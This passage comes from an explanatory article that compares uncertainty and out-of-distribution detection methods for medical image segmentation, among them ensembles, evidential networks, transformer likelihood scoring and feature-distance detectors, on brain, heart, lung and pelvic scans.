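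The case for the ensemble therefore rests on the corrupted scans. Under the most severe bias field, the single network had a small silent failure. Its Dice fell from 0.900 to 0.882 and its ECE rose from 0.077 to 0.096, but its mean uncertainty rose by only about 5%. For an overconfident network, ECE is roughly the error rate minus the stated uncertainty, so an increase of 0.019 means that errors per 1,000 voxels near the tumour rose by about 19 more than the network's uncertainty implied.

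Disagreement among the three networks rose by about 23% under the same bias field and by 31% under severe blur. The 23% is not on the same scale as the single network's 5%, because disagreement is a variance and grows with the square of the distance between predictions. Measured as a standard deviation, disagreement would rise by about 11% under the bias field and 14% under blur. The ensemble still responds more than the single network, but by a smaller margin.

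A steep rise in disagreement may also reflect the poor image more than any harm to the mask, since such a small drop in Dice leaves most outlines about as useful as before. The voxel results are consistent with this. As the corruption grew more severe, disagreement became slightly worse at locating errors, with the AUROC falling from about 0.87 to 0.86.

### A rise in the mean is not yet an alarm

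Shet and colleagues compared each clean scan with a corrupted copy. A hospital has only one version of each patient's scan, so it must decide whether the score is high without knowing what the score would have been on a better image.

Take five invented patients whose disagreement scores differ widely, and another five whose scores are nearly the same. Blur raises every score by exactly 30%:

| | Clean scores | Blurred scores | AUROC, blurred against clean |
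|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who differ widely | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 1.3, 2.6, 5.2, 10.4, 20.8 | 0.60 |
| Similar patients | 9, 9.5, 10, 10.5, 11 | 11.7, 12.35, 13, 13.65, 14.3 | 1.00 |

Among the similar patients, a threshold of 11.5 perfectly separates the blurred scans from the clean ones. No threshold does this for the other patients, because one low enough to catch the blurred scan that scored 1.3 would also flag four of the five clean scans. The mean score rises by 30% in both groups, so a graph of the average would not show this difference.

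The same holds for larger groups. If the logarithms of the clean scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and every score rises by 30%, then

AUROC = Φ(ln 1.3 / (s√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s = 0.1, the AUROC is 0.97. With s = 0.5 it is 0.64, and with s = 1 it is 0.57, which is little better than guessing.

Real patients probably do differ a good deal, if only because their tumours differ in size. In *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026*, Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues (2026) trained nnU-Net on the same 1,351 cases. The median volume of enhancing tumour was 1.04 mL in the tenth of cases with the lowest Dice and 18.66 mL in the rest. If tumours of these two sizes were balls, the scored area extended 2 mm beyond the surface, and networks disagreed only within 1 mm of the surface, that band of disagreement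 would fill about 42% of the scored area for the small tumour and 26% for the large one. Average disagreement on a clean scan would then be about 60% higher for the small tumour than for the large one, which is twice the rise that severe blur produced.

The study reports only average rises in disagreement, so we can't tell how well disagreement would identify individual corrupted scans. Shet and colleagues acknowledge that the relative rise is useful, not an absolute threshold. But disagreement can't serve as an alarm without a threshold or some other rule for judging a single scan.

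The average score may still be useful for monitoring a scanner, because differences between patients mostly cancel over many scans. With s = 1, the mean logarithm of 100 scores has a standard error of 0.1, and a 30% rise in the scores would shift it by 0.26. A hospital that knew its usual average could notice such a change within 100 patients, although it could not tell which of them had a bad outline.

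### A test on single scans

Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, measured failure detection scan by scan. They trained networks on BraTS or on UTSW, a collection from a Texas hospital, and tested each network on both datasets. They counted the worst fifth of the masks in each test as failures. They scored a single network's uncertainty by its average entropy over the predicted tumour, and the uncertainty of an ensemble of three networks by how little their masks overlapped.

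| Trained on, tested on | AUROC, one network's entropy | AUROC, three networks' disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS, BraTS | 0.871 | 0.930 |
| BraTS, UTSW | 0.807 | 0.899 |
| UTSW, BraTS | 0.760 | 0.808 |
| UTSW, UTSW | 0.905 | 0.852 |

This is better evidence for ensembles than the average rises are. In the largest test, with 357 UTSW patients and networks trained on BraTS, the 95% intervals did not overlap. But the single network's entropy was still quite useful, and it did better than the ensemble when both training and test scans were from UTSW. Le and colleagues also developed a method for a single network that replaces some of the network's internal image statistics with those of training scans and measures how much the mask changes. This method matched the ensemble on average.

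Le and colleagues looked for bad masks, not degraded images. If small tumours tend to produce both high disagreement and bad masks, differences between patients would make bad masks easier to detect, even though they would hide the effect of blur. The same score could therefore be good at detecting bad masks but poor at detecting blurred images.

### Why five folds are not a deep ensemble

By default, nnU-Net trains five networks. It divides the training cases into five parts, called folds, and trains each network on a different four, leaving the fifth for testing. On new scans, it averages the five networks' predictions. Their disagreement is a tempting uncertainty estimate because it requires no extra training or inference.

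Shet and colleagues avoided using the five networks as an ensemble on their labelled cases, because four of the five had trained on each case. Their other ensemble, three networks trained from different random seeds, had not trained on any of the 271 test cases.

The division into folds can also cause problems on entirely new scans. Suppose a dataset contains five examples of a rare tumour, all in one fold. Four of the networks train on these examples and the fifth never sees any. When a new patient has this tumour, the fifth network may disagree with the others because of how the data was divided, not because the dataset as a whole lacks examples. In a deep ensemble, only the randomness of training can make the networks disagree.

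Researchers often confuse deep ensembles with ensembles of networks trained on different folds. *Lost in the Folds*, published in May 2026, examined 14 segmentation studies from 2020 to 2025. Ten claimed to use a deep ensemble, but seven of those had trained their networks on different folds. One of the seven was the brain tumour study by Jungo and colleagues, who trained each of their ten networks on 90 of 100 patients.

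The same paper compared five fold networks with five true ensemble members on pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and photographs of the retina. Dice was almost the same, but the true ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets. On pelvic MRI, their average calibration error, which weights all confidence bins equally, was 0.167, compared with 0.193 for the fold networks. The fold networks matched the disagreement among human annotators slightly better on the CT scans and the photographs.

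The paper recommends true ensembles for detecting failures, but the evidence for this is weaker. The area under the risk-coverage curve improved only from 0.097 to 0.093, from 0.046 to 0.044 and from 0.057 to 0.055, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The true ensemble's networks also trained on all the training cases, 25% more than each fold network, so some of their better calibration may come from the extra data. Neither kind of ensemble was consistently better under natural shift, and the pelvic test had only four patients.

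### New patients and missed lesions

The challenge organisers also keep a validation set of 451 cases whose reference masks they do not release. It adds two groups absent from the training data: children, and patients with glioma from sub-Saharan Africa. Shet and colleagues submitted masks from their five networks, one per fold. Dice was 0.875 for the whole tumour, 0.814 for the core and 0.782 for the enhancing tumour, which is 0.050, 0.095 and 0.087 lower than on their own held-out cases.

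They warn that the comparison is uneven, since the internal scores came from single networks with slightly different settings. Kirscher, Metzger and colleagues removed that difference by running one network in the same way on both sets, and still found drops of 0.046, 0.092 and 0.086. The scoring software and the mix of patients still differed, and the organisers hide which group each case belongs to, so outsiders cannot attribute the loss to a particular population. Averaged over the regions, though, the loss was about four times that from the most severe artificial bias field. The corruptions used to compare the signals were mild compared with the change a network meets in new patients.

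Part of the loss came from small lesions. Some patients have several separate tumours, and the networks tended to outline the main one and miss the smaller ones. On average they missed between 1.6 and 2.5 lesions per case, depending on the region, and falsely detected between 0.3 and 1.1.

Disagreement offers little protection against such errors, because it is close to zero wherever all three networks confidently miss a lesion. In the laboratory, the reference mask would bring the lesion into the scored area, where its low values would reduce the patient's average disagreement and make the scan look safer. A hospital would have no reference mask, so the lesion would not count towards the average at all. When its networks miss a structure entirely, *IMPACT-Seg* excludes it from the detection scores and reports it separately as an undetectable failure. Shet and colleagues could not check whether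 disagreement flagged the patients with missed lesions, because the challenge did not give them the outputs they needed.

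## Training uncertainty to rise with noise

A single network's average uncertainty hardly changed when Shet and colleagues degraded brain scans. One way to get a stronger response is to train for it. *Uncertainty-Supervised Interpretable and Robust Evidential Segmentation* (Li, Sui and colleagues, 2025) sets rules for how uncertainty should behave near the edge of an organ and penalises the network during training for breaking them. *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach into a method called PriUS. A network trained this way should do well on a noise test, so a good result is harder to interpret.

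### Evidence for each class

Both methods use an evidential network, which gives each class a non-negative number, the evidence for that class, before computing any probabilities. With C classes and total evidence E, the basic version has

uncertainty = C / (E + C)

probability of a class = (evidence for the class + 1) / (E + C)

In *Towards Reliable Medical Image Segmentation by utilizing Evidential Calibrated Uncertainty*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a voxel with evidence of 40, 1 and 1 for three classes. Its uncertainty is 3/45 = 0.067, and the first class has a probability of 41/45 = 0.91. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1 and each class has a probability of 1/3. A single run of the network produces both the uncertainty and the probabilities.

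The uncertainty depends only on the total evidence. Evidence of 20, 20 and 2 also gives an uncertainty of 0.067, even though the two leading classes then each have a probability of 0.47. Predictive entropy would be high for such a voxel.

The meaning of the total evidence is also unclear. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, proved that a wide class of evidential training losses pushes the total evidence on familiar inputs towards 1/λ, where λ is a setting the researcher picks. With three classes, the ideal uncertainty is 0.03 for λ = 0.01 and 0.23 for λ = 0.1, regardless of the amount of training data. In their experiments on photographs, the supposedly epistemic part of the uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew. They regard these networks as OOD detectors rather than faithful measures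 of uncertainty.

### The rules and the corruption loss

Li and colleagues set three rules. Near a boundary, uncertainty should be lower where the edge is sharper and higher where there is more noise. Far from any boundary, it should be close to zero regardless of noise. PriUS keeps the first two rules and adds that uncertainty should fall steadily with distance from the boundary.

The rule for distant pixels is the most doubtful. One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that it can't hold once noise has swamped the image. It could also encourage silent failures, because if distance is measured from the reference boundary, as seems to be the case, a network that wrongly marks tissue far from the heart is trained to be certain about that error.

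PriUS enforces the noise rule in four steps:

1. Make two noisy copies of a training image, one noisier than the other.
2. Run the network on the original and both copies.
3. Average the uncertainty over a small patch around a pixel, once for each version.
4. Subtract the value for each version from the value for the next noisier one. The difference should be positive, and the network pays a penalty if it is negative.

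For each step up in noise,

penalty = max(0, −(increase in noise) × (increase in uncertainty))

Suppose the noise levels are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the patch has uncertainties of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25. The first step lowers the uncertainty by 0.05, so its penalty is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The second step raises the uncertainty, so it has no penalty. PriUS gives these penalties a high weight near boundaries and almost none elsewhere. The 2025 version concentrates on hard pixels, those whose uncertainty does not rise when noise is added.

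Nothing in the penalty depends on whether the pixel's label is correct.

### Results on heart MRI

Sui and colleagues tested PriUS on datasets including ACDC, a public collection of heart MRI scans. They measured the rank correlation of uncertainty with noise, which should be positive, and with edge contrast, which should be negative.

| Method | Correlation with noise | Correlation with contrast | Dice |
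|---|---|---|---|
| PriUS | 0.973 | −0.597 | 0.911 |
| Probabilistic U-Net | 0.881 | 0.062 | 0.868 |
| Test-time augmentation | 0.125 | −0.040 | 0.701 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.030 | 0.091 | 0.914 |
| Ensemble | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.868 |
| DEviS | −0.020 | 0.104 | 0.887 |

The Probabilistic U-Net, which generates several plausible masks for one image, came close to PriUS on noise without any noise penalty. DEviS is Zou and colleagues' evidential method.

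PriUS's uncertainty rose with noise because of the noise penalty. When Sui and colleagues removed only that penalty, the correlation between uncertainty and noise turned negative. The three penalties together did not reduce accuracy, as Dice was 0.911 with or without them. The training was fragile, though, because Dice fell to 0.547 without the distance penalty.

Some of the baselines look weak. An ensemble of U-Nets should not normally score 0.04 below a single evidential U-Net, and a Dice of 0.701 for test-time augmentation suggests a problem with the set-up.

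The noise scores also changed a great deal between the two papers. On the same heart dataset in 2025, dropout had a correlation of 0.636 with noise and the group's own method only 0.170. The scores may have changed because Li and colleagues defined the noise level by the mean of the added values, so a higher level made the image brighter, whereas PriUS varies the spread of those values. The image crops and the width of the boundary zone also changed, so the cause is uncertain, but a method's rank on this test evidently depends on how the test is set up.

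### Passing the test without finding errors

A network could satisfy the noise penalty perfectly by estimating the noise from an empty corner of the image and adding that number to the uncertainty of every pixel near a boundary. Its uncertainty would rise at every noise level, but because right and wrong pixels get the same addition, the ranking of pixels in the boundary zone would be no better than before. The network would also have learned nothing about a new scanner or an unusual heart.

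Two of the three peer reviewers of Li and colleagues' paper raised the related objection that the new measures looked "reverse-engineered" from the rules and losses. One of them still recommended rejection after the authors replied, but the conference accepted the paper.

An experiment on retinal photographs in the 2025 paper supports the objection. It measured the overlap between high uncertainty and wrong pixels, the same measure that revealed misplaced uncertainty in Jungo and Reyes's comparison. The full method raised the correlation between uncertainty and noise from −0.033 to 0.064 but lowered the overlap from 0.337 to 0.275. The contrast loss probably caused most of the drop, because the overlap was 0.286 with that loss alone and 0.338 with the noise loss alone. Compared with the original 0.337, the noise loss brought no real gain in finding errors.

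Li and colleagues accept this trade-off. They argue that humanlike uncertainty should come from the content of the image, not from access to the correct labels. This aim is coherent, but the resulting map describes the image, so a clinician who reads it as a guide to mistakes in the outline could be misled. Sui and colleagues report neither calibration nor overlap with errors for PriUS, so the correlation of 0.973 doesn't show whether its uncertainty falls on the errors.

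Uncertainty that rises with noise is useful whether or not the outline is right, because a technician can repeat a noisy scan while the patient is still there. Both papers also report results beyond clean images. The 2025 paper reports that its method's Dice and calibration were more stable than those of other methods as noise increased. It describes this as an OOD result, but the training had used the same kind of noise.

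PriUS's uncertainty also rose under blur, which was not one of its training corruptions. This is somewhat better evidence, and a variance that grows with the input's energy would not explain it. However, blur weakens edges, and the contrast loss had trained the network to be less certain at weak edges.

### DEviS: degraded images kept for testing

DEviS is trained with a penalty that discourages uncertainty on correctly labelled pixels and certainty on wrong ones. *SegWithU* (2026) describes a stricter version of this idea, which freezes the segmentation network and trains an added module to rank wrong voxels as more uncertain than correct ones. Such training targets errors directly, but the errors on training images may differ from those on a new kind of scan.

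Zou and colleagues added noise and blanked-out patches to test images of skin lesions, livers and brain tumours, and blur to the liver and brain scans. Under noise, the U-Net versions compared as follows:

| Test images | DEviS, Dice and ECE | Ensemble, Dice and ECE | Dropout, Dice and ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | 0.607, 0.119 | 0.425, 0.142 | 0.369, 0.163 |
| Liver CT | 0.800, 0.047 | 0.603, 0.077 | 0.607, 0.093 |
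| Brain MRI | 0.718, 0.0088 | 0.709, 0.0211 | 0.662, 0.0104 |

DEviS was best in each row, but its advantage depended on the underlying network. With nnU-Net on the noisy brain scans, DEviS had a Dice of 0.636 and an ECE of 0.0185, both worse than dropout's.

The paper also reports high overlap between uncertainty and errors, 0.866 for the U-Net version on clean brain scans.

On clean images, the reported overlap is within 0.04 of the Dice score for every method on all three datasets, so the calculation may partly measure the quality of the mask. Li and colleagues obtained only 0.269 for DEviS on heart MRI.

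Zou and colleagues also tested natural shifts, training on retinal scans from Johns Hopkins and testing on Duke scans of patients with diabetic swelling of the retina. The uncertainty distributions differed markedly between the two sets of scans, but they reported no detection rate.

After training on good retinal photographs, DEviS filtered a set of 159 good and 141 poor ones. It removed 80 of the poor photographs (57%) and 6 of the good ones (4%). This supports the claim that uncertainty can flag bad images without training on noise. However, the paper defines the filter's score as the average uncertainty over the reference region, which a hospital would not have.

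### VIDS-Seg: from adults to children

*VIDS-Seg* (Fischer and Özkan Elsen, 2026) ties uncertainty to how much a new image differs from the training images. In an ordinary Bayesian neural network, training fixes the distribution over the weights, so it is the same for every patient. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) introduced a distribution that depends on the test input and should widen when that input is unfamiliar.

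Doing this for all the weights of a U-Net would be impractical, so VIDS-Seg does it only for the last layer. A small added network takes a summary of the training images and a summary of the new image, and outputs a mean and variance for each weight in that layer. To imitate shifts, it trains on 40 small random samples of the training data, some of which are unusual by chance.

Fischer and Özkan Elsen trained on heart ultrasound from adults and tested on 5,796 images from children. Dice was above 0.90 for every age group except infants, where it was about 0.84 to 0.85 for all methods. They then correlated the uncertainty map with a map of the prediction error, before and after temperature scaling:

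| Method | Older children, raw | Infants, raw | Older children, scaled | Infants, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIDS-Seg | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| PHiSeg | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

PHiSeg, like the Probabilistic U-Net, generates several plausible masks. VIDS-Seg's uncertainty matched the errors best in both groups under a natural distribution shift absent from training.

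The results are weaker evidence that it detected the infants' images as out-of-distribution. Its lead over the ensemble was slightly smaller for infants than for older children, 0.13 against 0.15 before scaling. This correlation also stays the same if every value in the uncertainty map doubles, so it can't show whether uncertainty rose.

VIDS-Seg was also best at identifying infants whose hearts pumped out less than half their blood with each beat, with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.81 for PHiSeg. These scores come from the average of several estimates of pumping function, so they reflect the masks, not the uncertainty map.

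### What to hold out

| Method | Test | Was the shift in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Noise at several levels | Yes, the same kind |
| PriUS | Noise | Yes |
| PriUS | Blur | No, but training covered weak edges |
| DEviS | Noise, blur, blanked patches | No, added to test images only |
| DEviS | Diseased retinas, poor photographs | No |
| VIDS-Seg | Children | No |

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Pham, Cao and Huynh (2026) trained a separate monitor to predict when a network would badly outline instruments in surgical video. The monitor used the network's confidence, the shape of the mask, changes between frames and image quality. They trained it on five kinds of corruption and tested it on the sixth, holding out each kind in turn. Its AUROC was 0.814, close to the 0.827 it reached when trained on all six. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.481.

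The held-out kinds of noise were not completely new. When motion blur was left out, for example, Gaussian blur was still in the training set. The test frames also came from only three operations.

Pham and colleagues then checked whether the monitor was only detecting bad images. On corrupted frames alone, it separated failed masks from good ones with an AUROC of 0.946 over all severities, but only 0.807 to 0.861 within a single severity. Some of the higher figure therefore came from telling mild corruption from severe. The monitor could still distinguish failed masks from good ones at the same severity, but at one alarm threshold it flagged 40% of the correct masks at medium severity.

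A comparable test of PriUS would keep the noise training but use test scans with ghosting or from another hospital, none of them used to choose settings. At each severity, researchers would use AUROC to measure how well uncertainty separates wrong pixels from right ones, for networks trained with and without the noise penalty. If the penalty improved the AUROC, the network would have learned something about its errors beyond recognising noise.

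## Scans the model was never meant for: its own uncertainty against separate detectors

Hospitals sometimes send a segmentation network a scan of the wrong organ or the wrong type. Graham, Tudosiu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Transformer Models for out-of-distribution detection*, tested whether a network's own uncertainty would reveal the mistake. They trained networks to outline bleeding in head CT and then ran them on ten other kinds of scan, including CT of the colon and lungs and MRI of the heart and prostate. They also report that the tags describing each file's contents can be misleading in large clinical collections, so checking the tags may not prevent such mix-ups.

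They call these scans far-OOD and head CT with artefacts or corruptions near-OOD. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) instead uses near-OOD for a different disease in the same part of the body, such as a blood clot in the lungs, and far-OOD for a different part of the body. A near-OOD result may therefore concern image noise in one paper and an unfamiliar disease in another.

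### False bleeds in other organs

A colon scan shows no bleeding in the head, so any bleed the network outlines there is false. Graham and colleagues compared confidence in these false detections with confidence in correctly detected bleeds on 47 ordinary head scans. They tested a plain network's probabilities, an ensemble of five networks trained on different subsets of the data, and Monte Carlo dropout with five passes, averaging confidence over the voxels in each lesion.

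The two groups overlapped for all three methods, so no threshold could remove every false lesion and keep every real bleed. A ranking can still be useful with some overlap, and the paper only plots the overlap and doesn't report an AUROC. But many false lesions had very high confidence, a silent failure that uncertainty estimates are supposed to prevent.

For the near-OOD test, the researchers made 15 corrupted copies of each of the 47 head scans. These still contain bleeds, so the AUROC can measure how often a real lesion has higher confidence than a false one:

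| Head CT scans | Plain network | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Noise | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Flipped | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Slices missing | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Skull removed | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Background brightness changed | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| All brightness divided by 10 or 100 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

When Graham and colleagues divided the brightness of scans by 10 or 100, which could result from a simple software error, false lesions usually had higher confidence than real ones. Testing only noise would have missed this problem, because all three methods looked sound on noisy scans.

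The plain network's lead over the ensemble on unaltered scans is misleading. The plain network made many low-confidence false detections, which are easy to rank below real bleeds. If a network detects one real lesion and two false ones, one with higher confidence than the real lesion and one with lower, its AUROC is 0.5. Eight more low-confidence false lesions would raise the AUROC to 0.9, although the network would be worse and the high-confidence false lesion would remain.

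### Scoring how improbable a scan is

Graham and colleagues' alternative is a separate model that never sees the segmentation. It learns what head CT scans normally look like and gives each new scan a probability:

1. A network compresses the scan from 176 × 208 × 176 voxels to a grid of 11 × 13 × 11 positions, or 1,573 in total.
2. At each position, it replaces the compressed values with the closest of 256 learned patterns. The scan is now a sequence of 1,573 code numbers.
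3. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns from 687 head CT scans to predict each code from the codes before it.
4. For a new scan, the transformer gives a probability to each code that actually occurs, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the scan's score.

If a sequence had only three codes, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability would be 0.01 and its score −4.6. The 47 ordinary head scans averaged −5,803, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2.5% per code. Guessing at random among 256 codes would give 0.4% per code and a score of about −8,700. Colon scans averaged −10,809, so the transformer predicted their codes worse than random guessing.

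The score separated ordinary head CT from all ten other kinds of scan with an AUROC of 1.00. It did equally well on altered backgrounds, missing skulls and reduced brightness, where the segmentation networks' confidence had failed. It could not detect the two weaker levels of noise (0.49) and barely detected left-right flips (0.55), as expected given that heads are nearly symmetrical. The segmentation networks tended to produce few false lesions on these scans, and their confidence was still informative. Graham and colleagues therefore suggest rejecting very improbable scans first and using the segmentation network's uncertainty on the rest.

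They found that a cut-off at −7,000 would remove most of the scans with many false lesions. They seem to have chosen this value using the same scans they tested it on, so it needs confirmation on new ones. Counting false lesions also ignores missed bleeds, which may be the more dangerous mistake for a patient with a stroke.

The method needs the compression. When Graham and colleagues trained a transformer directly on the pixels of small pictures of clothing, it gave a higher probability to handwritten digits than to clothing. With compression, clothing correctly got the higher probability, possibly because fine texture dominates the probability of raw pixels, while the codes describe larger structures.

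For some of these corruptions, a far simpler detector might be enough. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) counted how many voxels of a scan fall into each range of brightness and measured how far this histogram was from those of the training scans. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of familiar scans. On seven kinds of unfamiliar MRI, the histogram method wrongly accepted 8% of scans on average, while dropout, an ensemble and entropy accepted 80% to 83%. On six kinds of unfamiliar CT, it accepted 43%, while the other three accepted 67% to 78%. A histogram doesn't record where anything is in the image, but changing the background or dividing the brightness by 10 alters it directly. Success on those corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a detector recognises anatomy.

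### Distance from the training scans

Other detectors use the segmentation network's internal features, the numbers that its middle layers compute, instead of its final probabilities. A new scan is suspicious if its features lie far from those of the training scans. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance D:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of the new scan's features, μ is the average of those features over the training scans, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

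Take just two features, x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and with a correlation of 0.9 across the training scans. The formula becomes

D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19

A scan at (2, 2) has a D² of 4.2, and a scan at (1, −1) has a D² of 20. The second scan is closer to the average in ordinary distance, but its D² is larger because one feature is high and the other is low, whereas the two normally rise and fall together.

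González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, applied this to an nnU-Net trained on 160 CT scans of COVID-19 patients. They shrank the features of each image patch to fewer than 10,000 numbers, computed the distance for every patch and averaged the distances over the scan. The method needs no retraining and only one run of the network. The AUROCs for telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones were:

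| Unfamiliar scans | Distance | Dropout | Test-time augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two other lung CT collections | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Familiar scans with added artefacts | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| COVID-19 patients from the researchers' own clinic | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Patients there with other lung diseases | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Spleen CT | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Colon CT | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.95 |

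Distance performed best in every row but one. The network's own uncertainty also did fairly well on spleen and colon scans. González and colleagues averaged uncertainty over the whole scan, whereas Graham and colleagues scored individual lesions, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. A colon scan could contain a false lesion predicted with high confidence and still have unusually high average uncertainty.

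Distance does less well on unfamiliar diseases in a familiar part of the body. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tested it on a lung tumour network. Its AUROC was 0.99 for scans of kidney cancer and of the healthy pancreas, but 0.87 for blood clots in the lungs, 0.85 for chest scans of patients who had tested negative for COVID-19, and 0.71 for patients with COVID-19. The network's softmax confidence did better on the last three groups, at 0.89, 0.87 and 0.89 respectively.

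Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan's solution was to train a random forest classifier on the same features, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar scans. Twenty of each were enough for good results. The classifier reached 0.96 on the blood clot scans and 0.93 on the COVID-negative scans. Someone has to choose the unfamiliar examples in advance, which raises the same worry as training uncertainty on noise and then testing it on noise. They therefore also tested scans from patients with COVID-19 and patients with breast cancer, two groups kept out of training, and got 0.95 and 0.97. The version meant for unknown kinds of scan still missed 69% of the blood clot scans with the smallest predicted tumours.

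### Two cases where uncertainty was enough

Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution detection for medical image segmentation*, found a way to make a network's own uncertainty much better at this task. They trained networks to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on FLAIR, a type of brain MRI. One version learned only lesion and background. The other also learned to label six regions of the brain, such as grey matter, white matter and the brain stem. They then tested 14 kinds of unfamiliar input, averaging uncertainty over every voxel. For ensembles of five networks, some of the results were:

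| Input | Dice for lesions, with regions | AUROC, lesions only | AUROC, lesions and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong MRI sequence, with contrast agent | 0.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Skull not removed | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Another collection of MS patients | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| Top and bottom slices missing | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

On familiar test scans, Dice was 0.68.

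A network trained to segment only lesions can label an unusual scan as background with high confidence. A network that outlines six regions has to label every part of the brain, which is harder in many places when the image is unusual. Missing slices may be the exception because much of the uncertainty comes from the borders between regions, and removing slices removes borders. In a single network with region labels, the AUROC for missing slices fell to 0.15.

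Lambert and colleagues also tried a distance based on the network's internal features. It scored at least 0.88 on every kind of input, even when the network was trained to segment only lesions. It is therefore easier to use when the anatomy has not been labelled, although Lambert's team generated their anatomical labels automatically.

In January 2026, van Lente, Pluim and colleagues reported in *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection* that a threshold on dropout uncertainty alone could separate all familiar scans from all OOD scans. Their network outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum on T2-weighted MRI taken just before each radiotherapy session. To measure uncertainty, they ran it 50 times per scan with dropout on and averaged the mutual information over the scan. The familiar test set had 65 scans from 10 patients.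 The OOD scans were of 10 healthy volunteers and used steady-state free precession, an MRI sequence with different contrast. Some radiotherapy departments also use this sequence, so a mix-up is realistic.

The result is encouraging but rests on few patients. A detector that missed a quarter of such scans would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. Van Lente and colleagues note that they had only one OOD dataset and that its scans differed in anatomy as well as contrast. For example, the patients had larger bladders because they followed a drinking schedule before treatment. Mutual information may therefore have responded to the contrast, the anatomy or both.

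### Why the results differ

The number of classes probably explains part of the disagreement. Van Lente and colleagues' network segmented three organs that are present in every pelvic scan of a man. Graham and colleagues' network segmented only bleeding, and Lambert and colleagues' weaker version segmented only MS lesions. An empty result is plausible for a lesion network, so the network can produce one with low uncertainty.

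Learning several organs isn't always sufficient, since the networks that Javanbakhat and colleagues trained on 15 organs in CT had low entropy on MRI.

Uncertainty also does not reliably increase with distance from the training data. Lambert and colleagues' lesion-only ensemble had an AUROC of 0.86 on T1-weighted MRI but 0.49 on the same kind of sequence with a contrast agent. Both are the wrong sequence for a network trained on FLAIR, and it found essentially no correct lesions on either. Adding a contrast agent hardly makes a scan more like FLAIR, so the large difference is hard to explain by distance alone.

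The choice of OOD set can reverse a conclusion about dropout even within one study. González and colleagues also trained networks on MRI of the prostate and the hippocampus, and tested each on scans from other collections. Dropout with 100 passes perfectly separated the familiar prostate scans from the OOD ones, as van Lente and colleagues also found. On the hippocampus its AUROC was 0.12, which means the familiar scans usually had higher uncertainty than the OOD ones. Ten passes had given 0.40, so more passes did not help.

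### An unfamiliar scan can have a good mask

In Lambert and colleagues' table, the ensemble with region labels has an AUROC of 1.00 for detecting both scans from the wrong MRI sequence and scans from another collection of MS patients. Dice was 0.00 on the wrong sequence, so all those masks were useless. On the other patients it was 0.67, practically the same as on familiar scans. Rejecting both groups is perfect OOD detection, but for the second group it means hospital staff must check masks that are no worse than usual.

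González and colleagues saw this with their distance-based method too. It flagged many scans from other collections that the network had segmented well, and it missed familiar scans with poor masks, where the lesions were small or unlike those in training. At their own clinic, it gave similar distances to patients with COVID-19 and patients with other lung diseases, although the masks were much worse for the other diseases.

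A detector can also score badly because it doesn't flag unfamiliar scans that the network segments correctly. One network in the benchmark by Vasiliuk and colleagues outlines vestibular schwannoma, a tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. On scans of patients with glioblastoma, a different brain tumour, entropy had an AUROC of 0.14 for recognising the scans as unfamiliar. The correct mask for these patients is empty, so if Dice counts as 1 for an empty predicted mask and 0 otherwise, the mean Dice of 0.86 implies that about 86% of the masks were correct.

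The researchers gave every empty mask an entropy score of 0, so those scans ranked below the familiar ones. If the remaining 14% all had higher entropy than every familiar scan, the AUROC would be 0.14. Entropy therefore seems to have picked out nearly all the scans with false tumours, which is what a hospital would want.

In a second paper from the same year, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Redesigning Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images*, propose a score that takes mask quality into account. They again set the threshold to keep 95% of familiar scans, and then compute

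expected performance drop = average over unfamiliar scans of (S₀ − S) if the detector accepts the scan, or 0 if it rejects it

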